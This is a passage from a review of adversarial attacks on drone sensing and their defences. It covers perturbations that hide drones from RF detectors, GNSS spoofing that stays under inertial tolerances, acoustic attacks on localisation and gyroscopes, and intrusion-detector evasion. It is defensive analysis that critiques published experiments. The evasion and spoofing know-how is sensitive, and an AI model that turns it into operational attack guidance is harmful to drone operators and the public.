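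Regular patterns can cause mismatches without any added light. If a fence has identical bars, a bar in the left image resembles several in the right one, and matching it to the wrong one gives the wrong distance. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that researchers led by Sara Rampazzi found this weakness in a range of sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. In one test, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system estimated that part of it was closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking.

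The university reports tests in simulation and with a real vehicle and sensors, but no drone flights. It mentions drones only as machines that the same weakness could affect, and does not give the number of trials or the size of the distance errors. There is also some evidence that the effect is hard to reproduce physically, since *DepthVanish* (2025) reports that plain repeated textures, which mislead stereo systems in software, performed poorly as physical patches. The Florida team used projection in its vehicle test, which may explain some of the difference.

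Rampazzi stresses that the problem can also arise without an attacker. This may be the more common danger for drones that fly close to fences or buildings with regular facades. For conventional algorithms, her team changed the software to recognise repeated patterns and stop the system from choosing a wrong distance. They changed the AI models themselves to respond differently to such patterns. A software change adds no weight to a drone, but the university gives no figures for how much processing either remedy needs or how often it prevents an error.

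## Radio experiments on drone detectors, control links and satellite navigation

Someone with a radio transmitter can try to hide a drone from a ground station, interfere with the drone's control link or mislead its satellite navigation receiver. These attacks call for different defences because a ground station often uses a learned model to recognise a drone's transmissions, a control link relies on cryptography and radio engineering, and a satellite navigation receiver relies on measuring exactly when signals arrive.

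### Early attacks on radio classifiers

Researchers attacked modulation classifiers before they attacked drone detectors. Modulation is the way a transmitter varies a wave's strength, phase or frequency to carry data. A monitoring station can use a classifier that recognises the modulation to work out what sort of transmitter is active.

Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, attacked a neural network that sorted short radio recordings into 11 types of modulation. A perturbation computed for each signal, about as strong as the background noise, could make the network misclassify every signal. This attack required knowing the network, knowing each signal in advance and aligning the perturbation with it exactly. Sadeghi and Larsson therefore also computed a single perturbation for all signals. With a tenth of the signal's power,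 it halved the network's accuracy, and it did far more damage than random noise of equal power.

In Sadeghi and Larsson's experiments, a perturbation computed on a substitute network and randomly shifted in time worked nearly as well as one computed with full knowledge of the target network, but against Gazit and colleagues' drone detectors, black-box attacks were much weaker than white-box ones. One possible reason is that Gazit and colleagues trained their substitutes on separate recordings, while Sadeghi and Larsson mention no such separation. Sadeghi and Larsson also used computer-generated signals and added the perturbation in software, so a real radio channel could not distort it.

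### Statistical tests for manipulated signals

Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning*, proposed two tests that might let a receiver detect an attack even if its classifier gives the wrong answer. A one-step gradient attack lowered their classifier's accuracy in distinguishing four types of modulation from 99.88% to 48.15%.

One test uses the peak-to-average power ratio of a signal with $N$ samples $x_i$:

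$$\text{PAPR}=\frac{\max_i |x_i|^2}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|x_i|^2}$$

Each type of modulation has a characteristic spread of these ratios, and the perturbation changes it. Distance weakens the peak and the average by the same factor, so it leaves the ratio alone. The other test uses the probabilities $p_i$ that the classifier assigns to the possible classes, and computes their entropy:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

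The entropy is zero when the classifier assigns all the probability to one class and highest when it assigns every class the same probability. The trained classifier's entropy was nearly always close to zero for clean signals and much higher for manipulated ones.

Both tests compare a batch of new signals with a batch of clean ones. This gives a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if both batches came from the same source. A manipulated batch should give a very low p-value.

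With batches of 50 signals, the power-ratio test gave p-values of 0.0004 or less for three modulation types. For 16QAM, the most complex type, the p-value was 0.24, so the test missed the attack. With batches of 200, that p-value fell to 0.014. The entropy test gave p-values below 0.00001 for every type at both batch sizes.

Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller also compared clean batches with other clean batches, where a good test should find no difference. With 50 signals per batch, the power-ratio test gave a p-value of 0.0044 for one type of modulation, and the entropy test gave 0.02 for another. At the usual 5% limit, two of the eight comparisons would have been false alarms. With 200 signals, the same p-values rose to 0.986 and 0.61. The larger batch is therefore needed to avoid false alarms as well as to catch the attack.

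Each test needs only a few sums and a sorted list, which a small processor can handle easily. The results are preliminary because every signal in a manipulated batch carried the perturbation, the signals were synthetic, and the attack was simple and not designed to evade the tests. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller expected the power-ratio test to work better over the air than the entropy test, since a real channel can itself lower a classifier's confidence.

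Later work tries to make the classifier less sensitive instead. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic (2026), in *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers*, added a rounding step inside the network. It replaces the network's internal description of a signal with 64 entries from a learned table of 128 patterns. A small perturbation often doesn't change which entries are chosen, so the step removes it. Under one PGD attack, this classifier's accuracy was about 90%, compared with about 33% for an otherwise similar classifier without this step. Its accuracy on clean signals was slightly lower (99.47% against 100%).

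The attacker in these tests knew the model, but the comparison covers only standard gradient attacks, run in software on strong, clean signals. A rounding step can make it hard for such attacks to find a useful gradient, so some of the apparent robustness may be due to weak attacks. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, clean the signal with a separate network before classifying it, and report better results than with adversarial training. They found that heavy cleaning damages the signal as well as the perturbation, while light cleaning leaves strong perturbations in place.

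### Over-the-air tests on drone detectors

Gazit and colleagues moved from classifiers to object detectors, and from software to real transmissions. In a shielded room, they recorded transmissions from four drones, the Mavic 2 Zoom, Mavic Pro, Mavic Air and Matrice 600. They then trained four versions of YOLO and a Faster R-CNN to find these transmissions in spectrograms. An attacker with full knowledge of a detector could almost entirely prevent it from detecting the Mavic 2 Zoom.

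For all four drones, they also tested an attacker who had trained substitutes for all five detectors on separate recordings. The table shows the detectors' average precision under attack in software tests.

| Drone to hide | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | YOLOv9 | YOLOv11 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mavic 2 Zoom | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Matrice 600 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
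| Mavic Air | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| Mavic Pro | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.92 |

Gazit and colleagues describe the results for the other drones as typically similar to those for the Mavic 2 Zoom, but the values range from 0.03 to 0.92. Two detectors still recognised the Mavic Pro about as well as detectors normally recognise the Mavic 2 Zoom. No detector was consistently the most robust. Faster R-CNN did best on two drones and worst on another.

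The over-the-air test used the same kind of attacker but only one drone, the Mavic 2 Zoom. The next table gives the missed-detection rate at each distance from the receiver, without and then with the attack.

| Detector | 3 metres | 5 metres | 7 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 1.7%, 100% | 0.9%, 100% | 3.0%, 100% |
| YOLOv8 | 1.0%, 100% | 0.2%, 100% | 1.3%, 99.5% |
| YOLOv9 | 0.7%, 71.5% | 5.2%, 100% | 9.6%, 100% |
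| YOLOv11 | 0.4%, 100% | 1.7%, 100% | 3.0%, 100% |
| Faster R-CNN | 3.9%, 90.3% | 2.9%, 90.7% | 7.6%, 87.5% |

The detector missed at least 87.5% of the drone's signals in 14 of the 15 combinations. In the other, YOLOv9 at 3 metres, it missed 71.5%, and the paper does not explain why.

The attack looks stronger over the air than in software, but this may be due to the change of measure. Unlike average precision, the missed-detection rate depends on a fixed score threshold, here 0.4. Suppose an attack lowers the score of every correct box from 0.9 to 0.3, and false boxes score 0.1. Average precision stays perfect because the correct boxes still rank above the false ones, but the detector misses every signal. Lowering the threshold might recover some detections but cause more false alarms. This would be a very low-cost defence, but the paper does not test it.

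In software, random noise of equal strength changed average precision for the Mavic 2 Zoom by no more than 0.01 on any detector, but the over-the-air tests had no noise control. Results for the other three drones partly make up for this, because the detectors still found most of their signals. Their missed-detection rate rose by at most 12.1 percentage points, and with Faster R-CNN it fell at every distance. However, these drones chose their channels independently of the target, so ordinary interference near the target's channel might also have left them detectable. The software control makes the attack signal's structure the likelier cause, but transmitting random noise as a control would have settled the question.

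The trial used idle drones at close range in an office and kept the target on one predetermined channel, whereas a drone in flight may change channels. The attacker also had substitutes for every type of detector in the trial, so this was not a black-box test.

### Missed drones and false alarms without an attacker

Drone detectors also fail when nobody is attacking them. In *Robust Low-Cost Drone Detection and Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Glüge, Nyfeler and colleagues (2024) built a detector from a consumer laptop with a graphics processor, a software-defined radio and a directional antenna. They recorded drones and remote controls in an echo-free chamber and mixed the recordings with Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and random noise.

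The networks had to classify each input as one of six types of transmitter or as noise. Their balanced accuracy, the average share of correct answers across the classes, was practically 100% when the signal was at least 40% as strong as the noise. It was still about 85% when the noise was 16 times as strong as the signal, but fell nearly to chance when the noise was 100 times as strong.

They then took the system to Lake Zurich and placed transmitters on a boardwalk 110 to 670 metres away. Balanced accuracy was between 0.79 and 0.81 for the four networks they tried. Most errors were cases where a transmitter was mistaken for noise or noise for a transmitter. The simplest network identified the DJI drone correctly in only 54% to 62% of recordings. The table shows how well that network separated transmitters of any type from noise.

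| Direction of the antenna | Transmitters recognised | Recordings without a transmitter recognised as noise |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the transmitters | 95.8% | 55.4% |
| At right angles | 85.9% | 92.4% |
| Away from the transmitters | 84.7% | 83.3% |

When the antenna faced the lake, the system reported a drone in nearly 45% of the recordings that were supposed to contain no drone signal. Glüge and colleagues suggest that someone may have been flying a drone on the far side of the lake, in which case some of these false alarms were correct detections. The trial also used transmitters on a pole, most of which were remote controls without an aircraft.

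A weak signal and a computed perturbation can both make a station miss a drone, so a missed drone is not evidence of an attack. But the networks made almost no errors on strong signals in the laboratory, so a strong burst that a model labels as noise is a possible sign of an attack and worth checking. This check would need a way to exclude Wi-Fi, which also produces strong bursts.

False alarms can have an equally ordinary cause, such as a controller that is switched on while its drone is off. Upadhyay, Paudyal and colleagues (2026), in *Controller-Only False Confirmation in Passive RF UAV Link Detection*, trained a detector to distinguish a drone linked to its controller from background signals. The detector confirmed 59 of 60 linked drones and rejected all 20 background recordings, but it also reported a linked drone in 30 of 60 recordings where only the controller was on.

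Adding such recordings to the training data and requiring stronger evidence for an alarm reduced these false confirmations to 5%. However, the stricter alarm rule confirmed only 40% of the linked drones and left 42% of all recordings undecided. Most of the difficulty came from one older model, the DJI Phantom 3. For the other two drones combined, the detector confirmed 97.5% of linked drones with only 2.5% false confirmations, even at the ordinary threshold. The equipment was within 2.5 metres of the receivers, so a weak signal does not explain the errors. Measuring a station's performance against an attacker therefore requires a baseline that includes idle controllers, which many published tests omit or count as drones.

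### What encryption, authentication and frequency hopping protect

An attacker can send a drone false commands without misleading a learned model. The open-source autopilots PX4 and ArduPilot exchange commands and telemetry in a message format called MAVLink. Its first version has neither encryption nor authentication, as *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026) notes, so an autopilot using it cannot distinguish its operator's commands from anyone else's on the same frequency.

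Encryption keeps outsiders from reading commands, telemetry or video. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2025) says it also prevents tampering, but that is true only if the scheme checks messages for changes, because some ciphers let an attacker alter an encrypted message without being able to read it. According to *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT*, some telemetry radios encrypt their traffic with one fixed key for the whole network, so the loss of a single radio can expose all the others.

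Message authentication lets the receiver check who sent a command and whether it changed on the way. MAVLink 2 offers this as an option called signing. The sender computes a signature from the message and a secret key, and the receiver repeats the calculation with the same key. According to MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)*, the signature is 48 bits long, so a random guess has about a one in 281 trillion chance of being correct. The receiver also rejects messages whose timestamp is more than a minute behind its own clock, which limits the reuse of recorded messages.

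ArduPilot's *MAVLink2 Signing* says that signing controls only whether the autopilot obeys a command and doesn't encrypt the data. MAVLink lets each system choose which unsigned messages to accept, but its documentation warns that signing has no benefit unless the system rejects all other unsigned messages.

Message signing adds modest overhead. PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* puts it at 13 bytes per message, which comes to 5,200 bits a second at 50 messages a second. That would take up 27% of the capacity of the slowest typical telemetry radios (19,200 bits a second) but only 2% of the fastest (250,000 bits a second). *Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs* (2025) reviews tests of several ciphers that combine encryption and authentication, run on a Raspberry Pi 4 (a small, cheap computer) with a common flight controller. It concludes that such protection is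 feasible but adds measurable computation and transmission time. Sharifi and colleagues report that hardware and performance constraints have nevertheless limited the adoption of signing.

Frequency hopping helps keep the link available during interference. The drone and its controller switch channels in a sequence they both know. If they use 40 channels equally and interference blocks four, they lose about 10% of their packets, which they can resend. An attacker who tries to block all 40 channels has to divide the available power among them. Hopping doesn't authenticate commands, and it fails if interference is strong enough on every channel.

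None of these measures secures a classifier that recognises drones by their transmissions. Such a classifier works with the wave that reaches its antenna:

$$y(t)=s(t)+v(t)+n(t)$$

where $s$ is the drone's signal, $v$ any additional transmission and $n$ noise. Encryption changes the data that $s$ carries but leaves $v$ in the sum. Authentication enables the drone to reject a false command, but the ground station has no key and no message to verify. Besides, the person who wants to hide a drone may be its rightful operator, who holds all the keys.

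Frequency hopping can make the station's task harder by scattering the drone's bursts over a wider band. *DroneShield-AI* (2026) lists hopping and encrypted links among the obstacles to radio detection. Gazit and colleagues kept their target on one channel, so their trial does not show whether hopping would strengthen or weaken the attack.

Some systems replace cryptographic authentication with a learned model that identifies a transmitter by tiny flaws in its hardware. This is attractive for cheap devices, but it gives authentication the weaknesses of learned models. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, tested this approach on ten low-power LoRa transmitters of a kind common in networked sensors. An attack that used almost no prior knowledge of the system made it misidentify 81.7% of packets. They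 added the perturbation in software, and a misidentified packet does not necessarily let an intruder in. But with full knowledge of the model, they could make as many as 98.9% of packets appear to come from a device of their choice. A 13-byte cryptographic signature is safer where a drone's radio has room for it.

### How jamming and spoofing affect a satellite receiver

Satellite navigation signals travel more than 20,000 kilometres and arrive much weaker than the receiver's noise. The receiver can find them only because each satellite repeats a known code. The receiver compares the incoming signal with its own copy of the code at different delays, and a peak appears where the two line up. Multiplying that delay by the speed of light gives the distance to the satellite, plus an error from the receiver's clock. With at least four satellites, the receiver can calculate its position and correct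 its clock.

Jamming raises the noise until the peak no longer stands out. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Threats in UAV Navigation* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these attacks and their countermeasures, describes a commercial receiver that could calculate a valid position only 14% to 16% of the time under strong jamming. Weaker jamming leaves the receiver working but makes its measurements less precise.

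Spoofing produces a false peak. Shifting the peak by 100 nanoseconds changes the measured distance to a satellite by 30 metres. If the shifts for several satellites are consistent, the receiver calculates a plausible but wrong position and reports no fault. The false signal may be synthetic or a delayed copy of the genuine one. Europe's Galileo system authenticates the data in some of its civil signals, but a delayed copy can carry genuine data, so a receiver also has to check its measurements.

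### Signal checks

The cheapest checks use values that a receiver already has. A receiver automatically adjusts its amplification to the strength of the incoming energy and measures how far each satellite signal stands out from the noise. According to Zeng and colleagues, a change in amplification together with weaker satellite signals suggests jamming. If the amplification changes but the satellite signals seem as strong as before, spoofing is more likely, because the added energy resembles a satellite signal. The comparison takes almost no computation, but natural changes in signal strength can cause false alarms.

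More elaborate checks look for distortions of the peak, which occur when the false signal overlaps the genuine one as it takes over. A method by Fang and colleagues detected 87% of attacks in a public collection of spoofing recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Reflections from buildings also distort the peak, so Sun and colleagues designed a method to separate them from spoofing. It detected 95% of attacks in one scenario from the same collection, also with 1% false alarms. In drone flights, Wei and colleagues combined signal strength with frequency shifts and detected more than 95% of attacks, with 5% false alarms.

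These figures are promising, but a 5% false-alarm rate is too high for a drone to act on every alarm. A receiver that made one decision a second would raise about 60 false alarms in a 20-minute flight, or 12 at a rate of 1%. Requiring three alarms in a row would reduce the 60 to fewer than one if the errors were independent, but they tend to come in groups because reflections from a building can last for many seconds. Waiting for more alarms also gives a false signal more time to move the drone.

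Machine learning can combine several of these values. In a comparison by Aissou and colleagues, cited in the survey, one tree-based model was 95.25% accurate, with 4.3% false alarms and a delay of two milliseconds, which would suit a small aircraft. Larger neural networks often score higher, but Zeng and colleagues warn that these networks need more computing power and a lot of good training data, and do worse when real interference differs from that data. Studies also use different recordings and attacks, so their accuracy figures can't be used to rank the methods.

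### Inertial and camera cross-checks

Accelerometers and gyroscopes do not depend on radio signals, so a drone can compare its satellite position with the movement they measure. If the satellite position jumps 100 metres while the accelerometers register a steady hover, one of the readings is wrong. Drones already carry these sensors, so this check requires only a software change. Feng and colleagues, whom the survey cites, compared turns measured by a gyroscope with changes in the satellite heading, which worked for quadcopters on straight and curved flights. In a later study, they trained a model on current and past sensor data, and it detected spoofing within a second of it starting.

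The limit of this check is drift. The software has to add up accelerations to obtain speed, and speeds to obtain position, so a constant accelerometer error $b$ causes a position error of

$$e(t)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,b\,t^2$$

after $t$ seconds. With an error of 0.05 metres per second squared, the estimate is wrong by 2.5 metres after 10 seconds and by 90 metres after a minute. The drone must therefore tolerate some disagreement and regularly correct its inertial estimate, usually with the satellite position. A false position that changes slowly enough can stay within the tolerance and gradually corrupt the estimate that should expose it.

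In road-vehicle experiments by Geng and colleagues, a gradual spoofing attack displaced the position by 157 metres within 100 seconds. Gao and colleagues turned a drone's heading by 1.13 degrees over 670 seconds without triggering an alarm. That error would put a drone about 20 metres off course for every kilometre it flew, which may matter little over open farmland but a great deal beside a power line. Inertial checks work well against abrupt spoofing but may only slow an attacker who spoofs gradually.

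A reference that does not drift in the same way can help detect spoofing. Wang and colleagues combined camera images with inertial data and detected 98.75% of spoofing attacks, in less than a second on average. Their method requires enough light, a suitable altitude and ground with recognisable features. Signals from mobile-phone base stations can provide another check, but only where there is coverage.

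For small consumer drones, Zeng and colleagues recommend a lightweight learned model, monitoring of the receiver's amplification, and simple consistency checks using cheap inertial sensors. Medium-sized drones can also carry a few extra antennas to measure the direction each signal comes from. Genuine signals come from satellites spread across the sky, whereas a single spoofing transmitter sends all its fake signals from one direction. Antenna arrays can also suppress signals from that direction, but they add weight, cost and computation.

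Software checks alone cannot restore a lost position. After detecting jamming or spoofing, a drone can ignore its satellite receiver and use its recorded movements to fly home, but the same drift limits how far it can safely fly. With the accelerometer error in the example, it could be 90 metres off after one minute and 360 metres after two, unless a camera or another reference corrected its course.

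## Sound experiments on localisation, drone detection and motion sensors

A drone without a satellite position, for example indoors, can estimate its location from the echoes of its own rotors. Ground stations also use sound to detect approaching drones. Both systems feed microphone recordings to a learned model, which an attacker could try to mislead with a computed sound. Sound can also shake the motion sensors that keep a drone level, without involving a microphone or a learned model.

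### A computed attack on localisation by sound

In Shor, Baskin and Bronstein (2026), in *On Adversarial Attacks In Acoustic Localization*, the drone has a ring of microphones around it. What each microphone picks up depends on the room:

$$m(t)=\sum_{\tau} r(\tau)\,s(t-\tau)$$

where $s$ is the sound at its source and $r$ is the room impulse response, which is what the microphone would record after a single sharp click at the source. The response contains the delay and strength of every echo. An echo from a wall 2 metres away returns after about 12 milliseconds, and one from a wall 5 metres away after about 29, so the mixture of echoes reveals the drone's position. A neural network learns to turn the recordings into two coordinates.

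Shor and colleagues assumed a white-box attacker who also has an acoustic model of the room and places a stationary sound source in it. They used projected gradient descent to compute one repeating sound meant to work wherever the drone is, and limited its strength relative to the drone's own noise. The table gives the results for an apartment, with coordinates scaled from 0 to 1.

| Condition | Mean localisation error |
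|---|---|
| No attack | 4.87% |
| Strongest attack | 37.4% |
| Strongest attack, with the defence | 5.73% |

In a room ten metres across, these errors would be roughly half a metre, 3.7 metres and just under 0.6 metres. A network that always output the centre of a square room would have an error of about 29% per coordinate, or 41% measured as a distance. Under the strongest attack, the network's estimates therefore gave little useful information about position.

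Ordinary noise also increased the error. With the strongest white noise tested, the error was 14.7% without an attack and 35.0% with one, so the attack added about 20 percentage points instead of 32. The experiment did not test random sound of the same strength as the attack, so it is unclear how much of the effect depended on the attack's computed structure. Shor and colleagues also tried to make the network report a position of the attacker's choice. This worked almost everywhere in the apartment for one target position but had practically no effect for another.

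Only the rotor noise clearly comes from a real recording. The researchers fitted a set of simulated sound sources to a recording of a drone in free space. They then used a neural acoustic field, a network trained to predict room impulse responses, to model how sound travels from the rotors and the attacker's source to the microphones. They describe this as real acoustic data, but the rooms come from Matterport3D and Replica, which are collections of 3D interior scans, so it is unclear how the data relate to real microphone recordings. No drone flew in the experiment and no loudspeaker played the sound. The researchers also computed the attack on the same positions they used to test it, so it may look somewhat stronger than it would be at new positions.

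### Using rotor phase to remove the interference

The defence relies on the drone's control over its own noise. A rotor's phase is the angle of its blades at a given moment. If the drone delays all its rotors by the same small time $j$, its own sound shifts by $j$ and the outside sound stays as it was. A microphone then records

$$m_j(t)=d(t-j)+p(t)$$

where $d$ is the drone's sound and $p$ the interference. At time $j$, the delayed drone sound has the value that it had at time 0 without the delay, so it cancels in a subtraction:

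$$m_j(j)-m_0(0)=\big[d(0)+p(j)\big]-\big[d(0)+p(0)\big]=p(j)-p(0)$$

Suppose the drone contributes 5 to both measurements, and the interference contributes 1 at the start and 3 at time $j$. The microphone measures 6 and then 8. Subtracting the first measurement from the second cancels the drone's 5 and leaves 2, the change in the interference. Repeating this for every delay in a rotor cycle recovers the whole interference except for the constant $p(0)$, which Shor and colleagues set to zero. The software subtracts the result from the recording and passes the rest to the network.

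They tried 20 combinations of limits on the attack's amplitude and power. With the defence, the error was between 5.68% and 5.73% in all of them, even where the attack was very weak. The remaining increase over 4.87% therefore probably comes mostly from the recovery procedure itself rather than from interference it missed.

This is an excellent result in software, but it would be hard to reproduce in flight. The procedure needs several seconds to recover one waveform because the drone has to run through a full cycle at every delay. The derivation holds only if the drone stays in place during that time, since any movement changes the echoes. It also assumes that all rotors turn at the same constant speed. Wu and Zeng (2023) point out in *Turning Noises to Fingerprint-Free "Credentials"* that a hovering drone must keep adjusting its motors slightly to stay balanced, and that moving air and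 payload also change the motors' speed.

The published noise tests cover the attack but not the recovery. Noise would probably hurt the recovery more, because each subtraction combines the noise of two measurements, making the result about 1.4 times as noisy as either one if the two are independent. The experiments also covered only two dimensions and assumed the drone's orientation was known, whereas a drone in flight needs its height and orientation too. On a drone that already locates itself by sound, the defence would need no extra sensors, but the drone would have to control each rotor's angle as well as its speed.

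Shor and colleagues make two claims that they did not test. They expect the method to work against several stationary sources at once, and they argue that an attacker could not react to the phase changes in time because sound takes time to travel.

### Ground detectors and natural noise

A ground array detects other people's drones by the sound of their motors and blades. According to DSIAC's *What is an acoustic drone detection system?* (2025), each sensor analyses sound in real time and sends its identity, its coordinates and the time of detection to a server, which combines the messages.

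Published tests of ground detectors appear to cover only natural noise, but they provide a baseline for future tests of attacks. Reuter, Ohlenbusch and Rollwage (2026), in *Improving acoustic drone detection generalization through pretraining and data augmentation*, set their detector's threshold so that 1% of background segments recorded with their own equipment caused a false alarm. They then measured the share of one- or two-second drone segments it detected at different distances.

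| Distance | One-second segments | Two-second segments |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 m | 99.0% | 97.7% |
| 50 to 100 m | 80.5% | 85.5% |
| 100 to 150 m | 52.2% | 67.5% |
| 150 to 200 m | 2.6% | 12.8% |

Listening for longer is a cheap way to improve detection at medium range, though it delays the alarm. The detector still missed about a third of the two-second segments at 100 to 150 metres, with no attacker interfering. A 1% false-alarm rate on one-second segments also means 36 false alarms an hour, which is too many if each one alerts an operator.

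Unfamiliar recording conditions made detection much harder. On the hardest of five outside collections of recordings, a network trained from scratch detected 16.6% of drone segments. Training first on general sounds, and then on drone recordings with artificial changes in pitch, background and microphone response, raised this to 66.2%. Like adversarial training, this training requires no extra computation when the detector is in use. The improved detector still reported a drone in 16.8% of washing-machine segments, 16.2% of chainsaw segments and 14.3% of insect segments. Like rotor noise, these sounds are steady and often harmonic.

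Conditions at the front in Ukraine are worse. Vilhurin, Sydorskyi and Shevtsov (2026), in *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios*, tested detectors on nine-second recordings from active combat zones, made in a different season and at different places from the training data. Their best system, which combines two networks, detected small drones in 73.9% of the recordings that contained them, and 92.7% of its alarms were correct. On the validation recordings, which they had used to tune the system, the detection rate was 97.0%. The 73.9% rate is the better guide to how the system would perform at a new site.

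The false-alarm rate is less certain than the 92.7% suggests. That figure implies about 148 false alarms among some 52,000 recordings without a small drone, or 0.3%. But only 2,549 of those recordings came from the ground-level microphones the system is meant for, and the rest came from a different type of microphone on towers. If all the false alarms came from the ground-level recordings, the rate there would be 5.8%, or about 23 an hour for a sensor that runs continuously.

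### Deliberate interference with sound recognition

Vilhurin and colleagues name sound mimicry as a tactic that could cause missed detections or false alarms, but they did not test it. Dong and colleagues list adversarial robustness as an open problem for systems that detect drones. Indirect evidence comes from a thesis, *Adversarial attacks and robustness in deep neural networks for sound event detection*, which reports that attacks were highly effective against one network that recognises everyday sounds but less effective against a network of a different design. Drone detectors use similar networks, so they are unlikely to be immune, but nobody seems to have measured how vulnerable they are.

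The closest test with real loudspeakers used Wu and Zeng's authentication system, which lets a delivery drone and a customer's phone confirm that they are near each other. Both record the drone's hum for three seconds and exchange the recordings over an encrypted link, and a classifier decides whether the recordings match. The system was 99.7% accurate in normal use. When the researchers played recorded drone noise loudly enough near one or both devices, more than 95% of the attacks succeeded if the system relied on the comparison alone. Music and news had little effect. Encryption didn't prevent the attacks, because the false sound entered through the microphones.

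Wu and Zeng then added two checks. The first rejects an authentication attempt if the surroundings are implausibly loud for the drone's own microphone, which sits next to the rotors. The second is a small classifier that detects the traces a loudspeaker leaves in a recording. The loudness check caught all the attacks on the drone's microphone that would otherwise have succeeded, and the classifier had low error rates even with loudspeakers and phones absent from its training data. Authentication took 4.7 seconds on average, mostly for recording, which is short enough for the checks to be practical.

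These results provide little evidence about ground detectors. A ground array picks up drones faintly and from far away, so the loudness check does not apply. Replaying drone noise is also closer to spoofing than to an evasion attack, because it might well fool a human listener too.

### Gyroscope resonance

In 2015, Son, Shin and colleagues used sound alone to crash a drone they had built themselves, which had a conventional feedback controller. According to *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021), this was the first demonstration of a sound attack on tiny mechanical sensors like the drone's.

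A drone's gyroscope contains a microscopic mass that vibrates on springs. When the drone rotates, the mass also moves sideways, and the sensor converts this sideways movement into a rotation rate. The mass has a natural frequency at which small pushes build up into a large movement, so sound at that frequency moves it even when the drone is not rotating. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) explains that the reported rate then swings between positive and negative values. The controller corrects for this false rotation and tips the aircraft over.

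None of this involves a learned model. The controller is a fixed formula that correctly processes the numbers it receives, so adversarial training offers no protection.

A disturbed gyroscope can still mislead a learned model that depends on it indirectly. *Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) targets the gyroscope that stabilises the camera mount. The false readings make the mount swing the camera, so the followed person jumps to another part of the image and the tracker may continue with somebody else. In simulations with five trackers, the attack made the tracker switch to the wrong target in 75.0% of trials and lose all targets in another 18.6%. Losing the target is weaker evidence of an attack than switching, because gusty wind alone made one tracker lose its target in 75% of trials but caused a switch in at most 17.6% of trials for any tracker.

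The paper reports a 95.5% success rate across 110 physical trials, 100 of them with the drone on a bench. In the other ten, the drone hovered with the sound source attached to it, and its own tracker switched targets six times and lost its target twice. The researchers also disturbed the mount without touching it, but only on the bench and at very short range. The flights show that the sound can disrupt a commercial tracker, but not that someone on the ground could do this from a distance.

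### Protecting motion sensors

The most direct remedy is to keep the sound away from the sensor. *Injected and Delivered* (2018) cites Soobramaney, Flowers and Dean's 2015 study of microfibre cloth as protection for gyroscopes. Cloth is light, but Li and colleagues consider it costly to isolate a camera mount from sound, because this often means redesigning the mount. They say the same of better filtering in the sensor's electronics, and expect to see both mainly in future drones.

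The vibration has to be filtered out before the sensor's output is digitised. The electronics sample the output far less often than the vibration repeats, so the vibration appears in the data as a slow movement, much as a spinning wheel can seem to turn slowly on film. Software that receives only these samples cannot remove the false movement with a simple filter, because real rotation looks similar.

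Software can instead compare the readings with the aircraft's expected motion. If the motor commands should produce a slow turn but the gyroscope shows a violent one, the reading is suspect, and the software can temporarily use the predicted value. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* credits Jeong and colleagues with a mitigation for acoustic attacks. Two methods from 2025, MARS and VIMU, use models of the aircraft's motion to detect false readings and recover from them. Li and colleagues argue that such methods do not suit camera mounts well. They consider it more promising to compare the gyroscope readings with movement in the camera image, since this needs only software, although an attacker may be able to manipulate the camera image too.

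In the simulations, trackers designed to compensate for camera movement or to ignore similar-looking objects switched targets more often than simpler ones, partly because they kept following something when a simpler tracker would have lost track of everything. Doubling the camera's frame rate reduced the attack's success because the image moves less between frames. This adds no weight, but the onboard computer has to process twice as many images.

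## Intrusion detection tests on recorded network traffic

Drones and ground stations can run intrusion detectors on messages and flight data. An attacker who feeds a drone false positions, for example, may try to make the detector classify them as normal. Most published tests of such evasion edit stored tables of data, without showing that anyone could send traffic that produces the edited values.

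### From packets to rows in a table

Intrusion detectors may work from packet headers, from statistics about a whole flow, or from the raw contents of packets, according to Saini, Chennamaneni and Sawyerr (2024), in *A Review of the Duality of Adversarial Learning in Network Intrusion*. A flow is a series of packets between two devices. Suppose a drone sends 51 telemetry packets of 60 bytes each, and exactly one second passes between the first and the last. The detector's software might turn this flow into one row:

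| Packets | Duration | Total size | Mean size | Mean interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 1 second | 3,060 bytes | 60 bytes | 20 milliseconds |

The columns depend on one another:

$$\text{mean interval}=\frac{\text{duration}}{\text{packets}-1},\qquad \text{total size}=\text{packets}\times\text{mean size}$$

If a researcher changes the mean interval to 40 milliseconds and leaves the other columns alone, the columns become inconsistent, because 51 packets at that interval take two seconds. The model will still classify the row, but no traffic could have produced it. Telemetry has similar constraints. For example, a drone that climbs at 2 metres per second for five seconds has to gain ten metres.

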